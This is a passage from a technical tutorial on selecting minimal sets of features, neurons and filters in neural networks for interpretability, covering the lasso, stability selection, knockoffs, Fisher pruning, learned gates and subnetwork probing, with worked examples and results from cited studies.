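*w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 − 1.84λ,  *w*₃ = 1.32λ.

The weight of *f*₃ shrinks as λ falls but reaches zero only at λ = 0. The lasso can therefore return {*f*₃} or all three features, but never {*f*₁, *f*₂}.

This happens because the penalty grows with the total size of the weights. Supplying *a* + *b* through *f*₁ and *f*₂ takes two weights of 1, for a total of 2, while supplying it through the rescaled *f*₃ takes one weight of √2.5, or 1.58. If the readout moves a small share δ of the signal from the pair to *f*₃, the penalty falls by 0.42λδ. The noise in *f*₃ adds only 0.25δ² to the error term, which is less than the reduction in penalty when δ is small enough. Using a little of *f*₃ therefore always lowers the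 sum of error and penalty, however small the penalty is.

The ratio of the two prices, 2 / 1.58 = 1.26, is also the quantity in the condition that Zhao and Yu made central to the theory. Call the features with a non-zero weight in the best readout from all features the true set, here {*f*₁, *f*₂}. For each feature *k* outside it, find the coefficients *c*ₖᵢ that best predict this feature from the members *i* of the true set. The irrepresentable condition requires

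|sum over *i* of *c*ₖᵢ × sign(*w*ᵢ)| < 1

for every such *k*. Here both coefficients are 0.63, the correlation of *f*₃ with *f*₁ and with *f*₂. They add up to 1.26, which is above the limit. Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is almost exactly what the lasso needs. If it holds with some margin, the lasso finds the true set once there are enough data. If it fails, no choice of λ finds the set reliably, with any amount of data.

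Whether the lasso selects *f*₃ depends on the signs of the true weights as well as the correlations. For the target *a* − *b*, the two coefficients cancel, so the sum is zero and the lasso leaves *f*₃ out. Zhao and Yu ran a nearly identical simulation with 1,000 samples. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the sum was 4/3, and the lasso selected the superfluous third feature first and never dropped it. It recovered the right pair when the weights were −2 and 3.

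The condition is hard to meet with many features. It is guaranteed if all correlations between features are below 1/(2*q* − 1) in absolute value, where *q* is the size of the true set. For a set of 20 features the limit is 0.026, and features from one layer of a network are usually correlated more strongly than that. Zhao and Yu drew correlation matrices at random and checked how often the condition held. With 32 features, of which 4 belonged to the true set, it held in 83 per cent of cases. With 256 features and a true set of 32, it held in under 20 per cent. When half of the features belonged to the true set, it never held with 64 or more features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann state a similar condition for forward selection. It adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, so it also gives 1.26 in the example.

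The lasso still gives the right answer if the tolerance accepts 75 per cent of the variance, because the feature it can't drop, *f*₃, is the one the analyst needs. But the analyst has to refit the readout before judging it, because the penalty also shrinks the weights that survive. Just before *f*₁ and *f*₂ enter, *f*₃ has a weight of 0.72 instead of 1.26, and the shrunken readout explains only 65 per cent of the variance. Without a refit, *f*₃ alone would seem to miss the 75 per cent mark, and the analyst would go on to a larger subset.

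### The elastic net and group penalties

If a layer contains two identical copies of a useful feature, the lasso has no reason to divide the weight between them in any particular way. Weights of 1 and 0 cost the same as 0.5 and 0.5. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights,

λ[α(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|) + ½(1 − α)(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²)],

where α sets the mixture. The squares sum to 1 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second, so the elastic net keeps both copies with equal weight. This makes the selection steadier and less likely to be minimal. It doesn't help with *f*₃, which the elastic net keeps whenever it keeps anything.

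Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used it to replace the last layer of image and text classifiers, leaving the backbone frozen. Standard solvers couldn't handle that much data, so the team wrote one that computes the whole range of solutions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, in hours on one graphics processor. They chose the sparsest solution whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. For a ResNet-50, this solution used roughly 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each category, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. On a smaller task with ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell further, from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent.

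The largest weights of a sparse last layer are a fair guide to which features it relies on, but those of an ordinary last layer are not. Wong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by restricting each layer to its ten largest weights per category. The ordinary layer's accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent, and it still reached 55.2 per cent when those ten features were left out instead. The sparse layer reached 69.8 per cent with only its top ten and 10.8 per cent without them.

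The sparse layer also helped people predict what the model would do. Participants saw visualisations of five features that the model used for an unnamed category, together with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that category. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the ordinary one, where guessing gives 33 per cent. The sparse layer was also used to examine a classifier of toxic comments that its makers had retrained to remove a bias against religious and other groups. It showed that words for such groups now counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly called toxic moved some of them below the threshold.

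Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used the elastic net to help select a smaller set of neurons in four early language models, including BERT and ELMo. They treated each number in a layer's output as a neuron. They trained a probe on all the neurons with elastic-net penalties, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and retrained the probe on the top 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of the full probe's. Because an accurate probe may still rank its neurons badly, they chose the penalties partly by how much better the top fifth of the ranking performed than the bottom fifth.

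For tagging parts of speech in BERT, a probe refitted on 400 of the 9,984 neurons was 95.9 per cent accurate, compared with 96.0 per cent using all of them. When Durrani and colleagues kept a fifth of the neurons without refitting the probe, accuracy was only 90.2 per cent. A harder task, labelling each word's grammatical role in the sentence, required 15 per cent of the neurons in BERT and 33 per cent in ELMo. With a looser tolerance of two percentage points, BERT needed only 7 per cent for this task.

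These 400 neurons serve all the part-of-speech tags together, whereas Wong and colleagues count features separately for each category. Thirty features for each of 1,000 categories could still involve all 2,048 features. A group penalty can remove a feature from every category at once, or remove a whole filter when the readout uses many positions in its map. It replaces the sum of absolute values with

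λ × sum over groups of √(sum of *w*ᵢ² within the group).

The square root is the length of a group's weight vector. Like a single weight in the lasso, the whole vector stays at zero until the group's covariances with the remaining error are large enough. The problem remains convex, and solving it takes somewhat more computation than solving the lasso.

Suppose *f*₁ and *f*₂ are two positions in one filter's map and *f*₃ comes from another filter. The covariances of *f*₁ and *f*₂ with the target are both 1, so their covariance vector has length 1.41. This exceeds the 1.26 for *f*₃, so the pair enters first, and *f*₃ then stays out at every λ. The group penalty thus finds the set that the lasso can't. However, analysts often multiply each group's penalty by the square root of its size so that large groups have no advantage. This lowers the pair's entry point from 1.41 to 1, so *f*₃ again enters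 first and stays in. The penalty on a filter with a 7-by-7 map is then seven times that on a single feature, and the method is likely to miss the filter if it is informative at only one of its 49 positions.

### Exact search

Best-subset search compares all subsets of each size, so it returns {*f*₃} at 0.75 and {*f*₁, *f*₂} at 0.95. Branch-and-bound methods skip some subsets, because removing features never improves a least-squares fit to the training data. If {*f*₁, *f*₃} reaches only 0.83 and the analyst needs 0.95, the search can skip *f*₁ and *f*₃ alone. Even so, Meinshausen and Bühlmann wrote in 2008 that such searches soon become infeasible as the number of features grows.

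A practical compromise is to run the lasso first and then search exhaustively among the features it keeps, an approach Zhao and Yu report from earlier work by Osborne and colleagues. With a mild penalty the lasso tends to keep too many features, but the search can remove the extras. An exhaustive search among twenty features is manageable. In the example, the lasso keeps all three features, and the search then finds the minimum at either tolerance. The result is exact only among the features the lasso keeps, since the search can't restore one that the lasso has dropped.

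### Correlated features and unstable selections

Even exact search can return a different subset on a new sample of inputs, because near-copies of a feature do almost equally well and the choice between them depends on chance. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for the lasso in a simple case. The target depends on a hidden signal and one other feature, and the analyst has two equally good, slightly noisy copies of the signal. With enough data, the lasso is equally likely to select either copy first, and it then selects the other feature before the second copy. Each run gives a reasonable readout, but we can't learn anything about the network from which copy it contains.

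A recent search for neurons in language models shows how much this can matter. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that signal that a model is making up an answer. They put trivia questions to each model ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron in the MLP blocks they computed

length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the block's whole output,

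and averaged this over the words that state the answer. The averages were the features of a logistic regression, a readout whose weighted sum passes through a sigmoid to give a probability, with the lasso penalty on its weights. They set λ by adding up two scores: the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers, and the model's own accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed.

In all six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand received a positive weight. In Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using these neurons identified made-up answers to trivia questions with 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.2 per cent for a classifier using equally many random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 95.9 and 58.2 per cent. The random neurons did better in only one comparison, scoring 50.6 per cent against 43.1 on the invented things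 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao, Chen and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. At higher factors, the models generally accepted false premises, gave up correct answers under pressure and followed harmful instructions more often, though some of these rates rose and fell.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on two models with 4 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The classifiers worked again. In Gemma 3 4B, between four and ten of the 348,160 neurons were enough to detect made-up answers, very well for biomedical questions and only modestly for questions people had typed into a search engine. But the choice of neurons was largely arbitrary:

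- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the lasso had left out.
- When they resampled the training data and selected again, the overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set. Two sets of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 0.43.
- After a refit with a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were among the equally many with the largest weights.
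- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets.

The selections for biomedical and search-engine questions had no neurons in common, but the classifier trained on the search-engine questions worked well on the biomedical ones. This is consistent with many interchangeable neurons carrying the same signal. A few neurons did recur, including one in layer 16 that was selected for two of the question sets and also in a medical version of the model.

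The evidence that these neurons cause made-up answers is weaker in this study. Switching off the nine neurons selected on trivia lowered Gemma's share of correct answers from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The two results differ by one percentage point, and one would not expect accuracy to fall after switching off neurons that produce false answers. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether switching them off simply made the model worse at everything.

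### Stability selection

One remedy is to repeat the selection many times and keep what recurs. In stability selection, the analyst draws a random half of the inputs, runs the lasso or any other selection method on it, and notes which features it selects. After about 100 such draws, the analyst keeps every feature that appeared in at least a share π of them. If each run selects *q* of the *n* features on average, the expected number of falsely selected features is at most

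*q*² / ((2π − 1)*n*).

With 2,048 features, 40 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 1,600 / (0.8 × 2,048), or just under one false feature. When there are more features than inputs, the 100 runs take about 25 times as much computation as one lasso fit on all the data.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 4,088 gene measurements from 115 samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that only those six could still be related to the outcome. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

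The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be picked by mistake. The second assumption is doubtful for a neural network, where some irrelevant features resemble relevant ones much more than others do. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by drawing the halves in pairs that don't overlap and by changing what the bound counts. Their bound limits how many features in the final set are ones that a single run would rarely select. For example, suppose each run selects 50 of 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.6. The final set then contains, on average, at most a quarter as many features with a below-average chance of selection as a single run does.

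Repeating the lasso doesn't remove a mistake that it makes every time. In the three-feature example, it selects *f*₃ in nearly every run, so *f*₃ looks stable. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore also randomise the penalty. Suppose we toss a coin for each feature in each run to set its penalty to λ or 2λ. When λ is small, the lasso selects *f*₁ and *f*₂ under every combination of penalties. It omits *f*₃ if the penalty on *f*₃ is doubled and at least one of the others is not, which happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations. *f*₃ therefore appears in about 62 per cent of the runs, and a threshold of 0.9 removes it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this version finds all features with large enough weights, and no false ones, in many cases where the irrepresentable condition fails. On the gene data, it ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one.

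Near-copies cause the opposite error. If ten features are equally good copies of one signal and each run picks one of them, each appears in about a tenth of the runs and none reaches the threshold. Faletto and Bien simulated this with ten such copies, ten weaker but useful features and 80 irrelevant ones. Stability selection ranked many of the weaker features above the copies, although any copy alone predicted better than any of them. For most subset sizes, it also predicted worse than the plain lasso. They propose grouping correlated features beforehand and counting how often a run picks any member of the group. The analyst then learns that the signal matters, but not which neuron carries it.

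These guarantees concern membership of the true set, which can differ from the smallest sufficient subset. *f*₃ has no weight in the best readout from all three features, so selecting it counts as a false selection. Yet at a tolerance that accepts 0.75, *f*₃ alone is the smallest sufficient subset.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test each feature against a fake. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, build a copy of every feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, without using the target. They then run a selection method such as the lasso on originals and copies together. Each pair gets a score *W*ᵢ, which is positive if the original does better and negative if the copy does. For an irrelevant feature both outcomes are equally likely, so the number of copies that win by some margin *t* is an estimate of how many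 irrelevant originals win by that margin. To keep the expected share of false selections below 10 per cent, the analyst takes the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number of *W*ᵢ ≤ −*t*) / (number of *W*ᵢ ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.10

and keeps the features with *W*ᵢ ≥ *t*. If 20 originals and one copy win by at least *t*, the ratio is 2/20 and the 20 features pass.

The guarantee holds for linear models with at least as many inputs as features. When there are more features than inputs, the analyst can use model-X knockoffs, which *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025) applies to linear models. To generate the copies, the analyst must know or estimate how the features vary together. Estimating this is easier with a pretrained network than in most fields, because anyone can run as many unlabelled images or sentences through the backbone as they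 like, although target data, such as recordings from a monkey, are scarce.

Knockoffs are less suited to very small subsets. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten features to meet a limit of 10 per cent. If only two neurons carried any signal, it would usually select nothing at that limit, however much data the analyst had.

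## Removing filters and weights inside the network

Dropping a feature from a linear readout removes one term from a sum, so the analyst can calculate the effect with an exact formula. There is no such formula for a weight inside the backbone, because the weight affects the prediction only through the layers above it. The analyst could measure the effect by setting the weight to zero, running the network on a sample of inputs and recording the loss. But BERT has 110 million weights, and at one second per run, testing each one once would take three and a half years. Researchers therefore either estimate the effect of removing each weight from gradients or learn a mask for all the weights together.

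### Estimating what a removal costs

The gradient *g* of a weight *w* is the slope of the loss: if the weight changes by a small amount *d*, the loss changes by about *gd*. Setting a weight to zero is often too large a change for the slope alone, so the estimate also includes the curvature *h*, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

change in loss ≈ *gd* + ½*hd*².

Removing the weight means *d* = −*w*, which gives

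change in loss ≈ −*gw* + ½*hw*².

Once training has finished, the average gradient is close to zero, since otherwise a small step would still lower the loss. That leaves ½*hw*². *Optimal Brain Damage* used this score and needed an extra pass through the network to compute the curvatures. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, avoid the extra pass. They take the gradient on each of *N* inputs separately and use the average of its square in place of the curvature. The score is then

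*w*² × (*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*_N²) / 2*N*.

Fisher pruning is named after the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities depend on a weight. The average squared gradient estimates this quantity.

Here are two weights on four inputs:

| Weight | Gradients | Sum of squared gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.0125 |
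| 0.1 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 16 | 0.01 × 16 / 8 = 0.02 |

Two weights, 0.1 and 0.5, can both have an average gradient of zero even though the network's predictions depend much more on the smaller one. In that case, pruning by magnitude removes the weight of 0.1 first because it is smaller, while Fisher pruning removes the weight of 0.5 first because the predictions depend less on it.

Magnitude has a more basic flaw in networks with ReLU units. If we double all the weights coming into a neuron and halve those going out, the network computes the same function, but the incoming weights' magnitude scores double. Their Fisher scores don't change, because each weight doubles while its gradient halves.

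Squared gradients approximate the curvature well only if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer and the predicted probabilities roughly match the actual frequencies. For the intercept of a readout that predicts yes or no through a sigmoid, the curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when the readout gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. If nine in ten answers are yes, the squared gradient also averages 0.09. If only half are, it averages 0.41, and the score is more than four times too high. An overconfident readout can therefore distort the ranking.

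Another problem is that a frozen backbone's weights were not trained on the new target, so their average gradients need not be zero. Theis and colleagues also derive the score without assuming that they are. They consider how far the pruned model's predictions move from the full model's, instead of the loss on the correct answers. This distance is zero when nothing has been removed and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. The same formula follows, except that the gradients should be averaged over the answers the model itself predicts. The score then estimates how well the pruned network imitates the full one, rather than how accurate it is.

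Neither version accounts for how other weights could compensate for the removal. If a linear readout gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two identical features with variance 1, each feature scores 0.25 under squared error, although either one could be removed without increasing the error if the readout were refit. Hassibi and Stork's method corrects for this by using the curvature for every pair of weights, which takes far more computation and memory.

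### Scoring whole filters

To score a filter, multiply its map by a number *m* that is 1 when the filter is present and 0 when it is removed. The gradient for *m* is the sum, over all positions in the map, of the activation times the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. Since *m* starts at 1, the score is the sum of the squared gradients divided by 2*N*. An ordinary backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, already produces all the values needed to compute the score.

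Effects at different positions can cancel. If a map has activations of 3 and 1, and the slopes there are 0.1 and −0.3, the gradient for *m* is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Removing the filter then has little effect on the loss, even though the activation at each position affects it. A score that adds up the absolute values of the two terms would rank the filter much higher.

Theis and colleagues applied their method, Fisher pruning, to networks that predict where people look in a picture, after training those networks to imitate larger models. To compare pruning scores fairly, they removed feature maps without retraining. Ranking filters by average activity or weight size did badly. Molchanov and colleagues' earlier score, which uses absolute gradients instead of squared ones, did as well as Fisher pruning.

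They obtained better results by including computing time. Their combined score is

estimated increase in loss − β × computation saved,

where β sets how much accuracy a given saving is worth. This changes which filters go first, since a filter with a large map and many inputs costs more to run than one with a small map and few. One network went from 2,803 maps to 553, and its running time per picture fell from 1.39 to 0.36 seconds. An analyst who wants the fewest filters should leave this term out, because the fastest network and the one with the fewest filters are generally different.

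### Scoring, removing and scoring again

A score describes one removal from the network as it stands. Pruning therefore usually proceeds in rounds:

1. Score every remaining weight or filter on a sample of inputs.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring one, or a small batch.
3. Refit the readout, retrain the remaining weights, or leave everything as it is.
4. Measure the loss on held-back inputs.
5. Repeat until the loss exceeds the tolerance, then go back to the last network that met it.

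The scores become outdated because each removal changes what the remaining parts contribute. Suppose two neurons always carry the same positive value and a later unit takes the larger of the two. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, but removing both at once loses the signal. Scoring again after the first removal shows that the second neuron is now necessary. Theis and colleagues note that estimates of a filter's computation also become outdated, because the filter has less to compute once some of the maps it reads are gone.

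This happens in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, several primary attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads do so mainly when the primary heads are ablated. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored each group by replacing its activations with their values on an altered prompt and measuring how far the model's preference for the right name fell. The backup heads scored 0.74, but the primary heads scored only 0.14 because the backups took over when the primaries were disrupted. The paper then repeated the test while holding randomly chosen later components at their original values so that they could not compensate. This time the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A search based on the original scores would have discarded the heads that normally copy the name.

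Recomputing scores during pruning seems to matter less in image networks. Hamblin and colleagues found that computing a gradient score once worked about as well as pruning in stages and recomputing the score each time. Abbasi-Asl and Yu found only a small advantage in removing one filter at a time. A reasonable compromise is to remove small batches and check, at the final size, whether a slower schedule gives a better result.

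### What refitting and retraining change

If the analyst removes filters or weights and changes nothing else, any remaining accuracy comes from weights the network already had, used as the network uses them. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the remaining features may still contain the necessary information while the old readout weights no longer extract it.

Refitting only the readout separates these two explanations. For the refitting experiment described earlier, which kept only each network's active neurons, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* reports these mean squared errors on test data:

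| Task and activation function | Neurons kept | Full network | After the cut | After refitting the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, ReLU | 3,879 | 0.0544 | 0.0851 | 0.0537 |
| Task 1, GELU | 431 | 0.0235 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 |
| Task 1, SwiGLU | 249 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Task 2, GELU | 502 | 0.0268 | 0.0357 | 0.0299 |

Removing 217 of the ReLU network's 4,096 hidden neurons raised its error by 56 per cent, even though those neurons together held at most 0.1 per cent of the importance. Importance was the size of a neuron's incoming weights times its readout weight, so it did not measure how active the neurons were or whether their small contributions added up. Refitting the readout removed the whole increase. On the second task, refitting recovered only about two thirds of what the GELU network had lost, so pruning had removed something that no new readout could replace.

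A successful refit shows that the surviving features are sufficient for a linear readout. It doesn't show that the original network relied on them in the same way or that each one is necessary, as *Revenge of Monosemanticity* also points out.

Retraining the remaining weights supports a weaker claim, because the network can learn new features to replace those it lost. A good result after retraining shows that a network of this size can learn the task from this starting point, but it may reveal little about the network before pruning. Theis and colleagues warn that retraining can also hide a poor choice of what to prune, especially in small networks that are quick to train. This is harmless if the goal is compression, but an analyst who wants to interpret the network should report accuracy both before and after retraining.

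### Removing filters by lost accuracy

When there are only a few hundred candidates, estimates are unnecessary. Abbasi-Asl and Yu remove each filter in a layer in turn and measure

accuracy of the current network − accuracy without the filter.

A filter's classification accuracy reduction (CAR) is the accuracy the network loses when that filter is removed. The method removes the filter with the smallest CAR, then measures the remaining filters again. The experiments used half of the ImageNet test images to choose filters and the other half to evaluate the pruned network. In the first layer of AlexNet, one round took about 45 minutes, and pruning the 96 filters one by one took 72 hours. Removing five at a time cut this to 14 hours without loss of accuracy.

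The full AlexNet classified 57 per cent of the test images correctly. Allowing a drop to 54 per cent, the method could shrink a single layer by between 15 per cent (the first layer) and 33 per cent (the fifth) without retraining. With retraining, it could shrink the third layer by 44 per cent. After losing half the filters in any one layer, the retrained network classified 50 to 52 per cent of the images correctly. These figures are for shrinking one layer at a time, with the others at full size, so they don't show that the whole network could be shrunk by as much.

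The retraining was more limited than usual. The surviving filters in the pruned layer kept their weights, the next layer changed fastest, and the other layers changed slowly. A good result therefore means that the rest of the network could adapt to those filters without changing their weights, although their inputs from the layers below could change slightly.

Many of the removed filters were near-duplicates, such as several that responded to similar colours, so the pruned layers lost little variety. But the choice of which duplicate to keep can be arbitrary. In LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, CAR and a ranking by outgoing weights led to about the same accuracy, yet when each method had reduced the first layer to eight filters, only four of those filters were the same.

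Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If removing a filter lowers the probability of the right category from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct and the filter's CAR is zero on that picture. Several such drops can add up to a wrong answer as more filters are removed. The loss increases with each drop, so it is the better criterion when many filters have nearly equal scores.

### Circuits that preserve one filter's activation

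An analyst can also prune everything that one internal feature doesn't need. For a target filter *f*, Hamblin and colleagues want the set of kernels that minimises

sum over images of |activation of *f* in the full network − activation in the pruned network|,

with a limit on the number of kernels and no change to the weights that remain. They replace the loss with the target filter's activation in the gradient scores, add up each kernel's scores over 2,000 images, and keep the highest. The score they preferred multiplies each activation that a kernel produces by the slope of the target there and averages the absolute values.

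They tested this on 60 filters in each of several image networks. Gradient scores preserved the activations better than weight magnitude did, because magnitude ranks a kernel the same for every target in later layers, whereas a gradient score measures its effect on one target. They also tested a version of AlexNet trained with a penalty pushing whole kernels and filters towards zero. In that network, the activations of all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers still correlated above 0.99 with the originals when only half of the relevant kernels were left. Some filters kept their activations well with one kernel in a thousand, while others lost them when many more kernels remained.

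Correlation is a lenient standard because it ignores scale. If a circuit's activations are all half as large as the originals, their correlation with the originals is still 1. Doubling them recovers the original values, so the circuit can predict the filter's activation. But it can't replace the filter inside the network, because the next layer would receive input at the wrong scale.

The 13-kernel circuit mentioned at the start allows a specific account of the mechanism. An image optimised to excite the filter looks complicated, but the strongest path through the circuit apparently detects a magenta dot right of centre.

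Hamblin and colleagues used the same method to test whether a filter that seems to do two unrelated jobs really does. One AlexNet filter responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. A circuit pruned to preserve either response lost the other first, which wouldn't be expected if both responses came from a shape that the pictures share. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and different ones after that. When the researchers mixed the pictures and split them at random, the two resulting circuits were nearly the same, so the difference came from the categories. This is evidence that a shared shape doesn't explain every such filter, though it comes from an old architecture.

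A filter that seems to detect only one feature can also be split into separate circuits. For a filter that detects concentric circles, Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to find one circuit for each of two arcs at different angles. Each circuit still responded to its arc at different sizes but no longer to arcs at other angles, and the two circuits shared fewer than a tenth of the kernels. The smallest circuit for a filter thus depends heavily on the images used to find it.

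### Learning the mask with random gates

Scoring methods evaluate parts one at a time. The alternative is to multiply each weight or filter by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent. The number of open gates changes in jumps, so Gao and colleagues substitute a smooth slope for the jumps. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) instead use random gates, known as hard-concrete gates.

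Each gate has one trainable parameter φ. On each training step, the computer draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculates

*s* = sigmoid((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + φ) / β),

*s′* = 1.2*s* − 0.1,

*z* = min(1, max(0, *s′*)).

The first line turns the random number into a value between 0 and 1. A higher φ makes high values more likely. The temperature β, usually set to 2/3, controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the second line stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the stretch gives the gate a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1.

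With φ = 0, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *s* = 0.04 and *s′* = −0.06, so the gate is shut. A draw of 0.5 sets the gate to 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 opens it fully. Gradient descent can learn from a draw only when the gate lies strictly between 0 and 1, where the loss is smooth in φ.

The penalty is λ times the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not zero. With these constants, the probability for one gate is

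sigmoid(φ + ⅔ log 11) = sigmoid(φ + 1.60).

A gate is open with probability 0.83 when φ = 0 and 0.08 when φ = −4. Unlike the lasso penalty, this penalty doesn't depend on the size of the weight behind the gate, so it doesn't shrink the weights that stay.

After training, the analyst drops the random draw and sets each gate to 1.2 × sigmoid(φ) − 0.1, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The gate is exactly 0 if φ is below −2.4 and exactly 1 if φ is above 2.4. A gate between 0 and 1 rescales its weight. A network with rescaled weights is not strictly a subnetwork of the original, so the analyst should round every gate to 0 or 1 and measure the loss again.

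Random gates can find combinations that removing one part at a time misses. In Hadad and colleagues' exclusive-or example, removing one of the two copies of *a* breaks the result, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works. Suppose each copy has a gate that is open with probability *p*, the gate for *b* stays open, and *a* is 1 half the time. The output is wrong when *a* is 1 and exactly one of the two gates is open, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* starts at 0.5, any penalty on open gates closes both. If *p* starts at 0.83, lowering it slightly raises the error, so the gates close only if the penalty per gate is above 0.33. The result can therefore depend on the starting value of *p* and how fast the penalty rises.

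A nearly closed gate is also slow to reopen. With φ = −4, it is non-zero on only 8 per cent of the draws and receives no gradient from the loss on the rest. If the search closes a useful gate too early, the gate may stay closed.

Louizos and colleagues trained the gates and the weights together. Each gate covered a whole filter or neuron by multiplying all its weights by the same *z*. They reduced LeNet's layers from 20, 50, 800 and 500 units to 9, 18, 65 and 25, with 1.0 per cent error. But the weights had adapted to the gates during training, so the small network did not already exist inside a larger trained one.

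### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, by Cao, Sanh and Rush, used these gates to study pretrained networks. The weights of BERT's 12-layer encoder stayed frozen, and training adjusted only the gates and a small readout for the task. In the main experiments, each gate covered one neuron. The penalty was zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed constant, so that training could find a good readout before it began to remove neurons.

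The three tasks were to tag each word's part of speech, to find which word each word depends on and in what grammatical relation (dependency parsing), and to recognise names of people, places and organisations. For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained a conventional probe with one hidden layer on the output of the full BERT, and they also fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. They ran everything again on two damaged copies of BERT. One had random weights in the encoder but kept its word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the input. In the other, everything was random. Such copies are a needed control because a probe may learn the task by itself. The scores are percentages:

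| Task | State of BERT | Subnetwork | Hidden-layer probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Names | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
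| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

Dependency parsing gives the clearest result. A subnetwork of the pretrained model scored within about three points of fine-tuning and 32 points above the best subnetwork of a random encoder, so the pretrained weights must contain much of the information used for parsing. For part-of-speech tagging, the lead over the random encoder is only six points, because the embeddings identify each word and that is often enough to determine its part of speech. The high score of 93.39 on this task is therefore weak evidence about the encoder.

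Cao and colleagues also conclude that the subnetwork probe is less able than the hidden-layer probe to learn a task by itself. The table only partly supports this. With everything reset, the subnetwork probe scored far lower on names (30.83 against 53.25). But the two probes scored nearly the same on parsing with the encoder reset, and the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher on parts of speech for both damaged copies.

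In the fine-tuning column, a model that started from a random encoder still reached 79.10 on parsing, more than the hidden-layer probe got from the pretrained BERT. So if an analyst prunes a network and then retrains all the remaining weights, a score in this range doesn't show that pretraining contributed anything.

Cao and colleagues measured how much the mask itself could have learned by counting its bits, one per gate. With one gate per neuron, the encoder's 72 weight matrices need 55,296 bits. They then tried coarser masks, down to one gate per matrix. With only these 72 bits, the subnetworks still did well on parts of speech and parsing. The hidden-layer probe was already much worse at around 20,000 bits, even counting only one bit per parameter. Since 72 bits can't store the grammar of English, most of the parsing ability must come from the frozen weights and the readout, which both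 probes had.

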